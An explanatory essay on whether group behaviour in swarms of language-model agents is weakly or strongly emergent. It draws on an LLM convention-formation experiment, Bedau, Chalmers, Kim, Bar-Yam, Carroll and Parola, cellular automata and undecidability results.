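# Weak and strong emergence in groups of AI agents, and how to tell whether swarm behaviour reduces to individual behaviour

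## What emergence means and what a swarm of AI agents is

Emergence occurs when a whole has properties or behaviour that its parts do not have on their own. Philosophers have argued about it since the nineteenth century, mostly using examples from chemistry, life and the mind. Groups of AI programs raise the same problem, and people can run them, record them and run them again. One of the simplest cases involves a choice between two letters.

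Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, built groups of 24 programs, each running a copy of the same language model. The software repeatedly paired two programs at random, and each had to name a letter, Q or M. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each program received a record of its own last five rounds but not of anyone else's, and its instructions did not mention a group. The game gave no advantage to either letter, yet in each group all the members ended up naming the same one. With ten letters to choose from instead of two, three of the four models tested (Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) reached agreement by the fifteenth round of play across the population, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Developers have since replaced all four with much stronger models.

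Each of the 24 programs is an *agent*: a language model, or another program, that repeatedly receives input, chooses an action and acts on its surroundings. Together they form a small *swarm*, which means many agents acting in a shared environment without one controller deciding each action. (The pairing software determined who met whom, but it did not pick the letters.) The *individual rule* is whatever links what one agent has seen to what it does next. Here the rule comes close to a habit: in tests on Llama 3.1, an agent whose first round had succeeded repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and an agent whose first round had failed switched 97.3% of the time. A *group-level variable* describes the whole group, and the obvious one in this game is the share of agents that name M,

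$$x_t = \frac{\text{number of agents naming M at time } t}{24},$$

which starts near one half and ends at 0 or 1. An agent names a letter. Only a group has a share.

### How a language-model agent chooses an action

A language model is a very large set of fixed numbers, called weights, that are used to compute the probability of each possible next word in any text. A surrounding program assembles that text, called the prompt, from standing instructions, the latest input and whatever record of earlier events serves as the agent's memory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. The computer then draws the next word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the harness has an answer it can carry out as an action.

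Because of the random draw, an agent can respond differently to the same prompt, so a tester can learn its rule only as a set of frequencies. Over 10,000 trials with an empty memory, Llama 3.1 named Q 49.2% of the time and M 50.8%. All the agents in each of these groups had the same weights, so any differences between them came from their memories, the shuffled order of the letters in the prompt, and the random draw.

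### Two definitions of weak emergence

On the loosest usage, a share is emergent simply because no single agent can have one. This usage is far too broad. A circle has a shape that its individual points lack, but anyone who knows that the points all lie at the same distance from a centre can infer the circle. The philosopher Mark Bedau gives this example in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* and calls such properties merely nominally emergent. He had already defined a narrower class in *Weak Emergence* (1997).

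Take a system made of parts, with a rule $D$ that fixes how the parts change from one moment to the next. Bedau groups the starting state, anything that enters later and any chance events under the heading of external conditions. A property of the whole is then weakly emergent if one can derive it from $D$ and the external conditions, but only by simulation. To simulate is to apply the rule to every part, step after step,

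$$s_{t+1} = D(s_t, e_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of all the parts and $e_t$ the external conditions at time $t$, and to read the property off the result. The alternative is a short cut, such as a formula that gives the answer for step one million without passing through the steps before it. Since chance events count as external conditions, the random draws of a language model do not put a swarm outside the definition. A person who had logged every draw could replay the whole game.

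Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, throws off debris in all directions for 1,103 steps and then stops growing. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find that out is to run it. Bedau intends the definition to depend on which derivations exist, whether or not anybody has found them. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps, and a genius who discovered a short cut would show that the property had never been weakly emergent. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by Jessica Wilson and others that a definition based on what one can derive describes our knowledge rather than the world. Bedau allows for degrees of weak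 emergence, since some properties have a short cut in principle that nobody could use in practice.

In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), David Chalmers calls a high-level phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the low-level domain. In an older note appended to the text, he describes emergence in this sense as a psychological property that depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and how hard the observer finds it to deduce the high-level truths from the low-level principles.

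The two definitions often agree, but they differ on the glider, a five-cell pattern in the Game of Life that returns to its own shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. Chalmers uses gliders as his clear case of weak emergence, because nobody would guess from the rule that such things exist. But once someone has worked through a single cycle, they can easily calculate the position of a lone glider after four million steps (a million cells away), so by Bedau's definition that position is not weakly emergent. The opposite happens in 3-3 Life, a variant in which birth and survival both require exactly three living neighbours. Every starting pattern quickly collapses into a few still or blinking fragments. An observer who has watched a few runs comes to expect the collapse, yet Bedau still classes the absence of endless growth as weakly emergent, because the observer learned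 it from experience rather than deriving it from the rule.

The same disagreement can arise over the letter game. Agreement on some letter was expected, because Ashery and colleagues took their predictions from the naming game, an older mathematical model of how pairwise matching spreads a convention. M's tendency to win more often than Q was more surprising, since agents with empty memories had shown no preference. By Chalmers's test, M's advantage looks weakly emergent and the agreement itself hardly does. By Bedau's test, surprise is irrelevant, and whether either result is weakly emergent depends on whether it can be derived from the individual rule without stepping through the game. In a sense broad enough to cover both Chalmers's and Bedau's examples, weakly emergent group behaviour follows in principle from the agents' rules and circumstances, though deriving it may require simulating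 them.

### Strong emergence

For Chalmers, a high-level phenomenon is strongly emergent when nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths in the low-level domain. His published 2006 chapter, *Strong and weak emergence*, adds that the phenomenon must arise from the low-level domain, since the definition would otherwise also cover phenomena unrelated to that domain. Applied to the 24 agents, the claim would be that someone who knew the weights, every prompt, the order of the pairings and every random draw still could not work out which letter the group settled on. Observers' bafflement at the result would not be evidence for this claim.

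Whether a property counts as strongly emergent depends on which low-level truths may be used to deduce it. Someone with a complete record of every letter that every agent named can find the group's final share by counting, so if such records are allowed, almost nothing about a swarm could be strongly emergent. Chalmers therefore also considers a reasoner who has only the low-level laws and the initial conditions. If that reasoner could not deduce the property, the laws governing the parts would be incomplete, and some further law would have to take effect when the parts entered certain arrangements. Philosophers call this downward causation, meaning that the whole affects its parts in ways that the parts' own laws do not account for. Bedau includes downward causation in his definition and reserves "strong emergence" for properties that depend on the parts but have causal powers irreducible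 to theirs. For him weak and strong emergence therefore exclude each other, whereas Chalmers expects strong cases to be weak ones too, since what nobody can deduce will usually also be unexpected. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence, and whether a swarm could be another is a separate dispute.

John Stuart Mill described the idea of emergence in *A System of Logic* (1843), before it had that name. He separated causes whose joint effect is the sum of their separate effects, such as forces, from causes whose joint effect is not, such as chemicals that react. George Henry Lewes coined the term "emergence" in 1875, according to the encyclopedia entry *Emergence*. C. D. Broad gave the doctrine its sharpest form in 1925. In a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, he held that some wholes have characteristic properties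 that nobody could deduce, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of their parts "in isolation or in other wholes". Chemical compounds were among his examples, but within a few years quantum mechanics had explained chemical bonding, and the doctrine lost much of its support as a result. In "More Is Different" (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws but denied that a person who knew those laws could work out from them how large collections behave. His main theme was broken symmetry, in which a system settles into one of several equivalent states even though its laws favour none of them. Ashery and colleagues also describe their agents' agreement as broken symmetry.

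### Supervenience, and three things "reducible" can mean

Most parties to these arguments accept that the whole depends on its parts, a relation called supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) says that one set of properties supervenes on another when no two things can differ in the first set without also differing in the second. Its example is a forger who copies a painting down to the last molecule. Her copy must share the original's colours and shapes, which supervene on the molecules, but not its price, which also depends on who painted it. For a swarm, the claim is that the group cannot differ without a difference in the agents or their relations. Two groups whose agents have identical weights and memories may still end on different letters because the agents were paired differently or the random draws differed. If the pairings and draws are also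 the same, the groups cannot differ. The dependence can also run in only one direction, so that the agents' answers fix the group's share but the share does not fix who answered what. Exactly 12 of 24 agents can name M in 2,704,156 ways, and the share is one half in all of them.

Supervenience does not separate weak emergence from strong, because the word "cannot" in its definition can be read in two ways. It may mean that a difference in the group without a difference in the agents would be a contradiction, or only that it would break a law of nature. Chalmers's strongly emergent phenomena supervene in the second sense, and would need extra laws to connect them to their base. Showing that a swarm supervenes on its agents therefore does not show that it reduces to them. Reduction requires supervenience and, on many accounts, something more. Tim Crane, whose view the entry *Emergence* summarises,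 distinguishes ontological reduction, which identifies the things at one level with things at another, from explanatory reduction, in which a theory of the lower level shows why the theory of the higher level is true. Someone who says that a swarm reduces to its agents may mean either of these, or that the swarm's behaviour can be predicted from the agents' behaviour.

The most modest claim is that the group consists only of agents related in the right way. This claim is about what exists, and it is plainly true of the letter game. If a swarm's members also write to shared files or a message board, the list of what exists has to include those too, but they are not emergent properties.

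It is a stronger claim to say that the agents *explain* the group. Bedau holds that weakly emergent behaviour reduces to the parts in its existence and its causes, but not in its explanation. Replaying a run of the letter game can show the memory and the random draw behind every choice. A reader may still be unable to say why groups of this kind agree, because the details of who happened to meet whom obscure the general pattern. Bedau criticises simulations in general on the same grounds, since they can be too detailed for anyone to survey and can obscure a simpler explanation that holds across many different systems.

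Prediction can succeed or fail independently of both. An observer of 3-3 Life can confidently predict the collapse from past runs of the whole grid without explaining it in terms of cells. In the letter game, the logged draws fully explain which letter won, but nobody has the log before the run, so the best forecast of a single run is a probability for each letter. A claim that group behaviour is "reducible" therefore needs to specify how accurate the prediction or explanation must be and what kind of information about individual agents it may use. Broad's phrase "or in other wholes" concerns the kind of information allowed. An agent with an empty memory has never met a partner who named the other letter, so testing that agent alone cannot reveal what it does after a mismatch. A forecast based only on such tests can fail badly even when the group's behaviour follows entirely from its members'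 rule.

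## Can a swarm of AI agents be strongly emergent?

Under Chalmers's definition, a group is strongly emergent if no one could deduce the truths about it from the truths about its members. There is a short argument that someone could deduce at least the behaviour of a group made up only of AI agents in this way.

1. Each agent is a program. Its weights stay the same throughout the run, and together with the harness they give every possible action a probability, for any prompt the agent might receive.
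2. Whatever enters a prompt comes either from a program (another agent's message, say, or the result of a calculation) or from outside. If it comes from a program, a computer can produce it again. If it comes from outside, somebody can record it.
3. Each random draw is a number, and somebody can record that too.
4. So a person who has the programs, the starting state, the outside inputs and the draws can recompute every action in order.
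5. The group's behaviour consists of those actions and their effects on files and other shared records. Truths about it are therefore deducible in principle, and it is not strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense.

Recomputing the swarm's behaviour doesn't require a transcript of what the agents did, so the deduction is not mere counting. The argument also meets the standard of deducibility that Broad thought chemical compounds failed. Jaegwon Kim (2006) discusses one of Broad's examples, silver chloride, in *Emergence: Core Ideas and Issues*. A chemist in 1925 had no file specifying what a silver atom would do in every possible surrounding. A language model's weights amount to such a file for an agent. They already determine how it responds to prompts that only a crowd of other agents would produce, even if no tester has tried those prompts. If an agent retrains itself during the run, the training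 procedure is one more program to rerun. Real reruns sometimes give different results, but only because some condition, often in the hardware, was not the same.

### Chance and the outside world

Language-model agents choose their words at random, so whether a group's exact outcome follows from the low-level truths depends on whether those truths include the random draws. If they do, as chance events do for Bedau, the exact outcome follows. If the draws are left out, perhaps because a physical source of noise supplies them, only a probability for each outcome follows. Kim accepts that there may be a statistical sort of emergence, in which the state of the parts gives the higher-level property a stable chance of appearing. But a group settling on a letter nobody could have predicted is not evidence of strong emergence, because a coin toss is unpredictable in the same way.

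Chance would support strong emergence only if an agent's probabilities changed with the group while its prompt stayed the same. Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M about half the time. Suppose that, with exactly the same prompt, they chose it 70% of the time whenever 23 other agents were running elsewhere. The program would not explain the difference. Once someone had ruled out a software fault, a law about groups would be a serious candidate explanation.

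The recomputation argument is harder to apply when agents interact with the outside world. If agents trade with people on an online market, a log of everything the people did is enough to recompute the agents' side of the trading, but only for that one run. Had the agents bid differently, the people would have responded differently, and no program gives those responses. The argument therefore applies to the swarm given its inputs, but not to the larger system of agents and people.

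Whether that larger system could be strongly emergent depends on the people in it. Chalmers argues that a being with unlimited powers of calculation, who knew all the physical facts and the facts about consciousness, could deduce the facts of economics. On his view, any strong emergence in a market would come entirely from the consciousness of the people in it.

Some abilities also depend on the surroundings but not on anyone's mind. In *A Mathematical Theory of Strong Emergence Using Multiscale Variety*, Bar-Yam (2004) gives the example of a key, whose ability to open a door does not appear in any description of the key alone. He classes such relations between a system and its environment as a type of strong emergence. A password held by a swarm is similar, since it is useful only if some server accepts it. But Bar-Yam grants that anyone who can examine both the key and the lock can infer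 whether the key opens the lock. Likewise, anyone who can examine both the password and the server can infer whether the server will accept the password.

### Could the group be conscious?

The argument is about behaviour, but Chalmers's one clear case of strong emergence is consciousness, which is not a kind of behaviour. He calls a system conscious when there is something it is like to be that system. He gives two reasons to think that nobody could deduce consciousness from physical facts. A colour-blind scientist who knew everything physical about brains still could not work out what it is like to see red. And there seems to be no contradiction in the idea of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody has any experience at all. If this is right, brain states produce conscious states only because of additional basic laws of nature, which he calls psychophysical laws.

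Earlier emergentists held similar views. According to the encyclopedia entry *Emergence*, Samuel Alexander thought in 1920 that a perfect calculator could predict every physical process, including mental processes, but not their emergent qualities. Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" with complete physical knowledge and thought that even this being could not have predicted how colours look to us. A person who recomputes a swarm is in much the same position, because the replay reproduces every word the agents exchanged but leaves open whether there is anything it is like to be the group. If a group of agents were conscious, then on Chalmers's view its consciousness would be strongly emergent, and recomputing the swarm could not show otherwise.

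This is a good argument for a conditional claim. Chalmers starts from the fact that he is conscious, and nobody has a comparable starting point for a swarm. Someone defending strong emergence in a swarm would have to show that the group itself has experiences, beyond any its members have. The replay also leaves open whether a single agent is conscious, so the problem is not specific to groups. Chalmers distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour. A new quality could have no physical effects, in which case a conscious swarm and an unconscious one would produce identical logs.

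Most of what people say about swarms concerns properties of another kind. Kim gives a test for telling them apart, which he calls functional reduction. First, define the property by its causes and effects. Then find the lower-level state that has those causes and effects. Pain, for example, might be whatever state tissue damage typically causes and that in turn causes avoidance. If neuroscientists find a brain state that fits, the occurrence of pain follows from facts about brains and behaviour plus a definition, with no extra law linking the two levels. (Kim himself doubts that any such definition captures how pain feels.)

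A norm in the letter game passes this test easily. We can say that a group has a norm in favour of M when repeated matching has put it in a state that leads its members to keep naming M. Memories full of successful rounds with M are such a state, so anyone who knows the memories and the agents' rule can deduce that the norm exists. Agreement and division of labour look equally easy to define by their causes and effects. Collusion is more disputable, because it seems to require intentions, and some philosophers would deny that intentions can be defined this way.

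### Downward causation

Defining the norm leaves open what effects it has. Suppose 20 of the other 23 agents now name M, and a newcomer with an empty memory names Q. The newcomer will probably meet an agent that names M, lose points and switch. It seems natural to say that the group's norm changed the newcomer's behaviour. This looks like downward causation, which many emergentists regard as essential. Timothy O'Connor's definition, reported in *Emergence*, requires a strongly emergent property to influence the parts of the system.

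Kim argues that emergentists cannot have downward causation, in which a group-level property such as a norm changes the states of individual agents. Let $N$ be the norm at noon and $N^*$ the norm one minute later, and suppose that $N$ causes $N^*$. The later norm requires a suitable state of the agents, $P^*$, and $P^*$ guarantees $N^*$ whatever happened before. So $N$ can cause $N^*$ only by causing $P^*$, which is downward causation. But $N$ itself depends on the agents' state at noon, $P$. Since $P$ is sufficient for $N$, and $N$ is by assumption sufficient for $P^*$, $P$ is sufficient for $P^*$, and $N$ makes no causal contribution beyond that of $P$.

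Kim argues that $N$ cannot be a middle link in a causal chain from $P$ to $P^*$, because a base such as $P$ does not cause what emerges from it. The remaining option is that $P$ and $N$ are each a sufficient cause of $P^*$ every time this happens. Kim finds this implausible, and it would also mean that emergent properties do not make the distinctive contribution that emergentists claim for them. Philosophers call this the exclusion argument, because the lower-level cause excludes the higher-level one.

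Anyone who wants to maintain that norms affect agents can best reply by denying that there are two causes. Bedau points out that an ocean wave can dislodge a grain of sand from a sand castle, and nobody counts the wave and its water as separate causes. A weakly emergent cause is made of the smaller causes, so it cannot conflict with them or be redundant. The causation is not circular either, because the process takes time. The norm at noon depends on the agents' states at noon, but it affects only their later states, which determine whether the norm persists.

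This reply also explains why it is useful to mention the norm. There are 1,771 ways to choose which 20 of the 23 other agents name M. In each, the newcomer has a 20/23 chance of meeting an agent that names M. If it behaves like the Llama 3.1 agents, it switches with probability 0.973 after failing in its first round, so overall it changes its letter about 85% of the time. This result depends only on how many of the other agents name M. But someone who gives this reply has given up strong emergence, since the norm has no power that the agents lack. Kim can accept the reply, because in a passage quoted in *Emergence in Agent based Computational Social Science* (Dessalles, Ferber and Phan, 2008), he allows talk of downward causation when a single cause has descriptions at two levels.

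Another reply lets an emergentist keep the extra power. Kim's proof that $P$ is sufficient for $P^*$ uses $N$ as an intermediate step, and $P$ may be sufficient only because of a further law about that particular arrangement of the parts. Chalmers finds nothing incoherent in such laws, though he knows of no compelling example. He thinks one is most likely to be found in quantum mechanics, where on some interpretations a measurement makes a system jump in a way that the usual equation does not allow. *Levels, Emergence, and Three Versions of Downward Causation* (2000) describes the strong version of downward causation as conflicting with contemporary science.

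In a swarm, a law of this kind would have to make a computer output a word that did not follow from the model's weights, the prompt and the random draw used to sample the word. Anyone who has all three can check for this by rerunning the step at which the newcomer switched.

### Two other things "strong" can mean

Some researchers call group behaviour strongly emergent without meaning that nobody could deduce it. Bar-Yam uses the term for a constraint on a whole system that no part or smaller subset reveals, and his main example is a parity bit, the extra digit that computers use to detect errors. Take three bits $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1, and require their sum to be odd. Of the eight possible combinations only 100, 010, 001 and 111 remain. If these are equally likely,

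$$P(a,b,c)=\begin{cases}\tfrac14 & \text{if } a+b+c \text{ is odd}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each bit on its own is then equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each pair is equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11, just as if the two bits were independent. Yet any two bits determine the third. Observing all three bits once does not reveal the rule either, since 100 could also have occurred without it. Bar-Yam therefore attributes the property to the ensemble, his term for the set of possible states and their probabilities.

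Three voting agents can reproduce the example. Agents A and B vote yes or no at random. Agent C reads both votes and then votes so that the number of yeses is odd. The records of any one or two agents look like coin tosses, but the records of all three show that the number of yeses is always odd. Judging by the votes alone, this is strong emergence in Bar-Yam's sense, but anyone who reads C's instructions can deduce the pattern.

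Bar-Yam attributes such constraints to the environment, which selects the states a system may occupy. In a matching example, all three agents vote at random and the harness discards every round with an even number of yes votes. No agent's rule then contains the constraint, so complete knowledge of the agents alone would not reveal it. But the harness is also a program, so the recomputation argument still holds once the description includes the harness.

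Someone who watches only part of this swarm could easily mistake the voting rule for a mysterious influence of the group on its members. Suppose an outsider tries to change votes after a round has ended, and the harness rejects any change that would make the number of yeses even. The outsider can then reverse two votes but not one. An observer who sees only A and B will find that a change to A's vote sometimes takes effect and sometimes fails, depending on whether the outsider also changed C's. Other constraints are easier to detect from part of the group. Bar-Yam's social examples include an organisation with a fixed total budget, where one team can gain only if another loses. If four agents must each gain or lose one unit and the total must stay the same, no three of them can all gain, so an observer of three could begin to suspect a rule.

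Müller proposed a different meaning of strong emergence in 2004, for simulations made of many interacting programs. Dessalles and colleagues call it "M-Strong" to prevent confusion. Emergence is weak in Müller's sense when only an outside observer perceives the collective pattern. It is M-Strong when the agents themselves perceive the pattern, describe it in different terms from their individual interactions, and change their behaviour as a result. Dessalles and colleagues illustrate the difference with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In the original model, agents of two colours look only at their immediate neighbours, and each stays put even if five of its eight neighbours are the other colour. A small disturbance can still lead to separate districts, which only the researcher sees. In an altered version, each agent thinks of itself as a member of a community, knows that newcomers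 must live among their own colour, and expects a penalty for disobeying. Districts form again, this time because the agents have an idea of the group.

The letter game was not M-Strong, because no agent could see what the group was doing. It could become M-Strong if the harness added a line to the prompt stating that 19 of 24 agents had named M. An agent could then describe the group as settling on M and switch for that reason. Language-model agents need no special design to do this, since they can read about their own group on a message board or in a log and describe what they find.

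Dessalles and colleagues go further and say that once agents respond to such a representation, its effects may not be directly reducible to the individual level. That is right relative to a model like Schelling's original, whose rule does not take a report about the whole group as input. It does not follow for a language model, because the model's weights already determine how it responds to text about groups, and the report is one more input, which a program computed from the agents' answers.

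### Carroll and Parola's typology

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, classify emergence without relying on surprise. They compare a detailed theory with a coarser one. Let $a$ be the detailed state and $\Phi(a)$ the coarse state that corresponds to it, and let $E_\alpha$ and $E_\beta$ be the rules that carry each forward in time. The coarse theory emerges from the detailed one when

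$$\Phi(E_\alpha(a)) = E_\beta(\Phi(a)),$$

at least approximately and under suitable conditions. In words, running the detailed system and then summarising it gives the same answer as summarising it first and running the summary.

| Type | What it requires | An example from Carroll and Parola | A possible case in a swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | A coarse theory that works, with no assumption that the system has parts | Classical mechanics as a limit of quantum mechanics | The same test, with the swarm treated as one undivided state |
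| 1, local | Each large unit consists of particular small ones | The Earth's centre of mass, which suffices to predict its orbit | A team of agents treated as a single unit |
| 2, nonlocal | Large-scale variables that depend on many scattered parts | A treaty in international relations | A norm held across the whole swarm |
| 3, augmented | Some large-scale variables that the state of the parts does not determine | Consciousness, on some theories | A group property that even a complete record of agents, files and messages leaves open |

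Within Type 1, they also distinguish simple summaries from complicated ones by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the summary. Calculating a centre of mass takes only a formula, while identifying a glider in the Game of Life takes something close to a list of the cell patterns that count as one. The share of agents naming M is a simple summary, whereas "the agents are quarrelling" would need a long specification of which messages count as a quarrel.

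Types 0 to 2 are all forms of weak emergence, and a swarm does not automatically qualify as any of them. The share $x_t$ depends on agents scattered through the group, so it fits Type 2, but only if the present share is enough to predict the next one. Two groups with the same share may contain agents with different memories. If agents with five past successes are slower to switch than agents with one, the groups will develop differently, and a coarse theory that uses only the share will fail. The theory would also need some information about memory.

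Carroll and Parola's equation for Type 3 shows what strong emergence would add. In slightly simplified notation, the next state of part $i$ is

$$a_i(t+\Delta t)=E_i^{\text{self}}[a_i]+E_i^{\text{int}}[a_i,\{a_j\}]+\sigma_i[a]\,E_i^{\text{new}}[a_i,\{a_k\},\{\bar b_q\}].$$

The first term depends on the part itself and the second on its interactions with the parts $a_j$. The factor $\sigma_i$ is zero in small or simple arrangements and becomes nonzero only when the whole system is in certain states. Other parts $a_k$ and new variables $\bar b_q$, which the parts do not determine, then also influence the part. The Type 2 equation has the same form without the $\bar b_q$.

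A harness that starts sending every agent a summary of the group once there are 100 members would behave like the Type 2 version. Someone who had tested only small groups would have no reason to include the last term, and in a large group the whole would seem to change how its members behave. Carroll and Parola call this "counterfeit downward causation", because the detailed state still determines everything. For Type 3, the agents would have to respond to something that was not in any prompt, memory, file or random draw.

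### The best case for a strongly emergent swarm

Carroll and Parola's Type 3 gives defenders of strong emergence their best answer to an old dilemma. If a theory of the parts makes false predictions about the whole, the theory seems to be wrong, and if its predictions are true, the whole seems to reduce to the parts. Type 3 describes a theory that is accurate wherever people have tested it, in small systems, but does not apply to large ones, so success in small tests would be weak evidence about large groups. Carroll and Parola see no reason in current physics to believe in such a thing for fundamental particles, and many reasons to doubt it. But language-model agents are complex, and Carroll and Parola suggest that Type 3 might be more natural where the parts are themselves complex, "from biological cells to human agents".

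A defender can combine this with the argument from consciousness. Suppose a sufficiently large and connected group became conscious, and its consciousness affected the physical world, as some interpretations of quantum mechanics hold it does by collapsing the wave function at measurement. Chalmers treats that combination as a coherent possibility for conscious beings. The computers in such a group would not do only what their programs specify, even if computers in every smaller group tested had done so.

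This case is coherent, but it is weaker for AI agents than for cells or people. Biologists infer what a cell does from experiments, often on a few cells at a time, and may well miss an influence that appears only in larger numbers. Engineers specify the operations of a computer chip, and producing the next word requires the same arithmetic whether the prompt came from one person or from a thousand agents. An influence from outside that arithmetic would look like a computing error that depended on the state of the group. Investigators can look for such errors in a swarm of any size by rerunning individual steps. A defender can avoid this check by holding that the group's consciousness has no physical effects, but strong emergence would then make no difference to anything the swarm does. Bedau complains that strong emergence plays no part in contemporary science, and it isn't needed to explain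 any result in Ashery and colleagues' letter game.

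## When a swarm can only be predicted by running it

Anyone who has a swarm's programs, starting state, outside inputs and random draws can recompute everything it does, but this takes about as much work as the swarm did. A useful forecast needs a calculation that takes less work, and not every process is known to have one. An idealised planet has one. Pioneer Works' *Picture This* points out that a formula immediately gives the outcome of a million revolutions around a star, without following any of them.

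Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* when no calculation reaches its result with much less work than the process itself. The term is misleading because such a process may still reduce to its parts, meaning that their rule and starting state determine everything that happens. "Much less work" is also vague. *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (2024) speeds up simulations by composing a rule with itself so that one update covers several steps, but a modest saving like this doesn't show that a process is computationally reducible.

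### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Two cellular automata show the difference. Each is a row of cells, and each cell has the value 0 (white) or 1 (black). A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 rules of this type, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

In Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. With $\oplus$ for this "exactly one" operation, known as exclusive-or,

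$$x_i(t+1) = x_{i-1}(t)\oplus x_{i+1}(t).$$

Now apply the rule twice. The old value of cell $i$ appears twice, and since any value combined with itself gives 0, it cancels:

$$x_i(t+2) = \big[x_{i-2}(t)\oplus x_i(t)\big]\oplus\big[x_i(t)\oplus x_{i+2}(t)\big] = x_{i-2}(t)\oplus x_{i+2}(t).$$

The two-step rule is the one-step rule with the distance doubled. Doubling again gives four steps, then eight, and in general

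$$x_i(t+2^k) = x_{i-2^k}(t)\oplus x_{i+2^k}(t).$$

After 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) steps, a cell's value depends on just two cells of the starting row. Other numbers of steps can be split into powers of two, with one jump for each power. One million is a sum of seven powers of two, so a cell's value after a million steps is the exclusive-or of 128 starting cells. Computing it step by step would take hundreds of billions of updates.

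Rule 30 also uses an ordinary "or", written $\vee$, which gives 1 if either value is 1 or both are. The rule combines the cell with its right-hand neighbour in this way, and then takes the exclusive-or of the result and the left-hand neighbour:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_{i-1}(t)\oplus\big(x_i(t)\vee x_{i+1}(t)\big).$$

When Rule 30 is applied twice, no cell's influence cancels out, so the result depends on all five cells within distance two. A cell's new colour depends on whether $p+q+r+qr$ is odd or even, where $p$, $q$ and $r$ are the left, centre and right cells. Wolfram remarks in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that all the complexity comes from the term $qr$. Without it the rule would be Rule 150, which mathematicians can treat completely with standard algebra. For example, if Rule 150 starts from one black cell, the colour at step $n$ in the column next to the centre depends only on whether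 $n$, written in binary, ends in an even or an odd number of zeros.

Rule 30 started from one black cell produces a centre column that looks random. Finding its $n$th cell by running the rule takes about $n^2$ updates. In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for answers to three questions about this column, one of which is whether any method can find the $n$th cell with less than about $n$ units of work. He suspects none can, and he had found no regularities using statistical tests and neural networks. But proving that no such method exists is hard. According to Wolfram, almost all the lower bounds mathematicians have proved for such problems amount to little more than the time needed to read the digits of $n$.

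*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) doesn't settle whether Rule 30's centre column has a shortcut, but it makes some progress on one narrow class: machines with a fixed number of internal states that read the binary digits of $n$ from last to first. Such a machine needs only four states for the column in Rule 150, but at least 8,191 for Rule 30's centre column. This rules out the simplest formulas of this type, but no other kind of shortcut. A rule with a multiplied term can also have a shortcut. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) derives a fast formula for a count in Rule 22, which is symmetric and, like Rule 30, has nonlinear terms.

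Bedau treats computational irreducibility and weak emergence as the same thing. By his definition, the state of Rule 90 after a million steps is not weakly emergent, because there is a short cut for calculating it without simulating every step. Nobody knows whether the millionth cell of Rule 30's centre column is weakly emergent. The definition depends on whether a short cut exists, not whether anyone knows of one, so a failed search is evidence of weak emergence but not proof. A researcher who calls a swarm's behaviour weakly emergent in Bedau's sense is therefore claiming that no short cut exists, when usually we know only that nobody has found one.

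Whether a system has to be run to be predicted can also differ between two of its properties. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, uses the fact that a Rule 30 pattern grows by one cell at each end in every step. We can therefore calculate, without running the rule, that a pattern starting from a single cell will be 2,000,001 cells wide after a million steps.

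### Questions that no procedure can answer

Some classes of questions about large systems are harder still because they are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can correctly answer every question in the class, however long it runs. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) proved that a class of group averages is undecidable, and presented this as support for Anderson's argument in "More Is Different".

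Gu and colleagues study the Ising lattice, which physicists introduced as a model of magnets. It is a grid of spins, each of which is 0 or 1 and interacts only with its immediate neighbours. Their lattice is infinite, but the same block of interactions repeats throughout, so a description of one block covers them all. An external field fixes the spins along one edge. They ask what the lattice looks like in its ground state, the arrangement with the lowest energy.

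The proof makes the lattice do a computation:

1. It is possible to design a block of spins whose lowest-energy arrangement computes any chosen logical operation, with the input on one side of the block and the output on the other.
2. Such blocks fit together so that each layer of the lattice holds the next row of a cellular automaton. The fixed edge holds the starting row, and the ground state records the automaton's whole history.
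3. Some automata, including the Game of Life, can carry out any computation that a computer can. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops.
4. Extra "magnifier" blocks turn entirely to 0 or entirely to 1 depending on the value of one automaton cell. If they are large enough, they dominate the lattice, and the share of spins in state 1 then reveals how the computation turned out.

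No procedure can therefore give this share for every such lattice, because it would solve problems that have no general solution. Gu and colleagues extend the proof to correlations between spins and to most other averages that physicists care about. The share of agents naming M is the same sort of quantity as the share of spins in state 1, so a group average may also be impossible to forecast.

The proof does not carry over directly to a finite swarm, because it needs an infinite lattice to hold a computation that may never end. Running a finite swarm always settles what it does within a stated number of steps. Even what a finite system will ever do can be computed in principle. If a Rule 30 row has $n$ cells joined in a ring, it has only $2^n$ possible states, so it must begin to repeat itself within $2^n$ steps. The same reasoning covers agents with limited memory and storage, once the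 random draws and outside inputs are given. Even 100 cells have about $10^{30}$ states, so the calculation is often impractical, but it is still possible in principle. The theorem also concerns the whole class of lattices, and Gu and colleagues grant that many particular ones are soluble.

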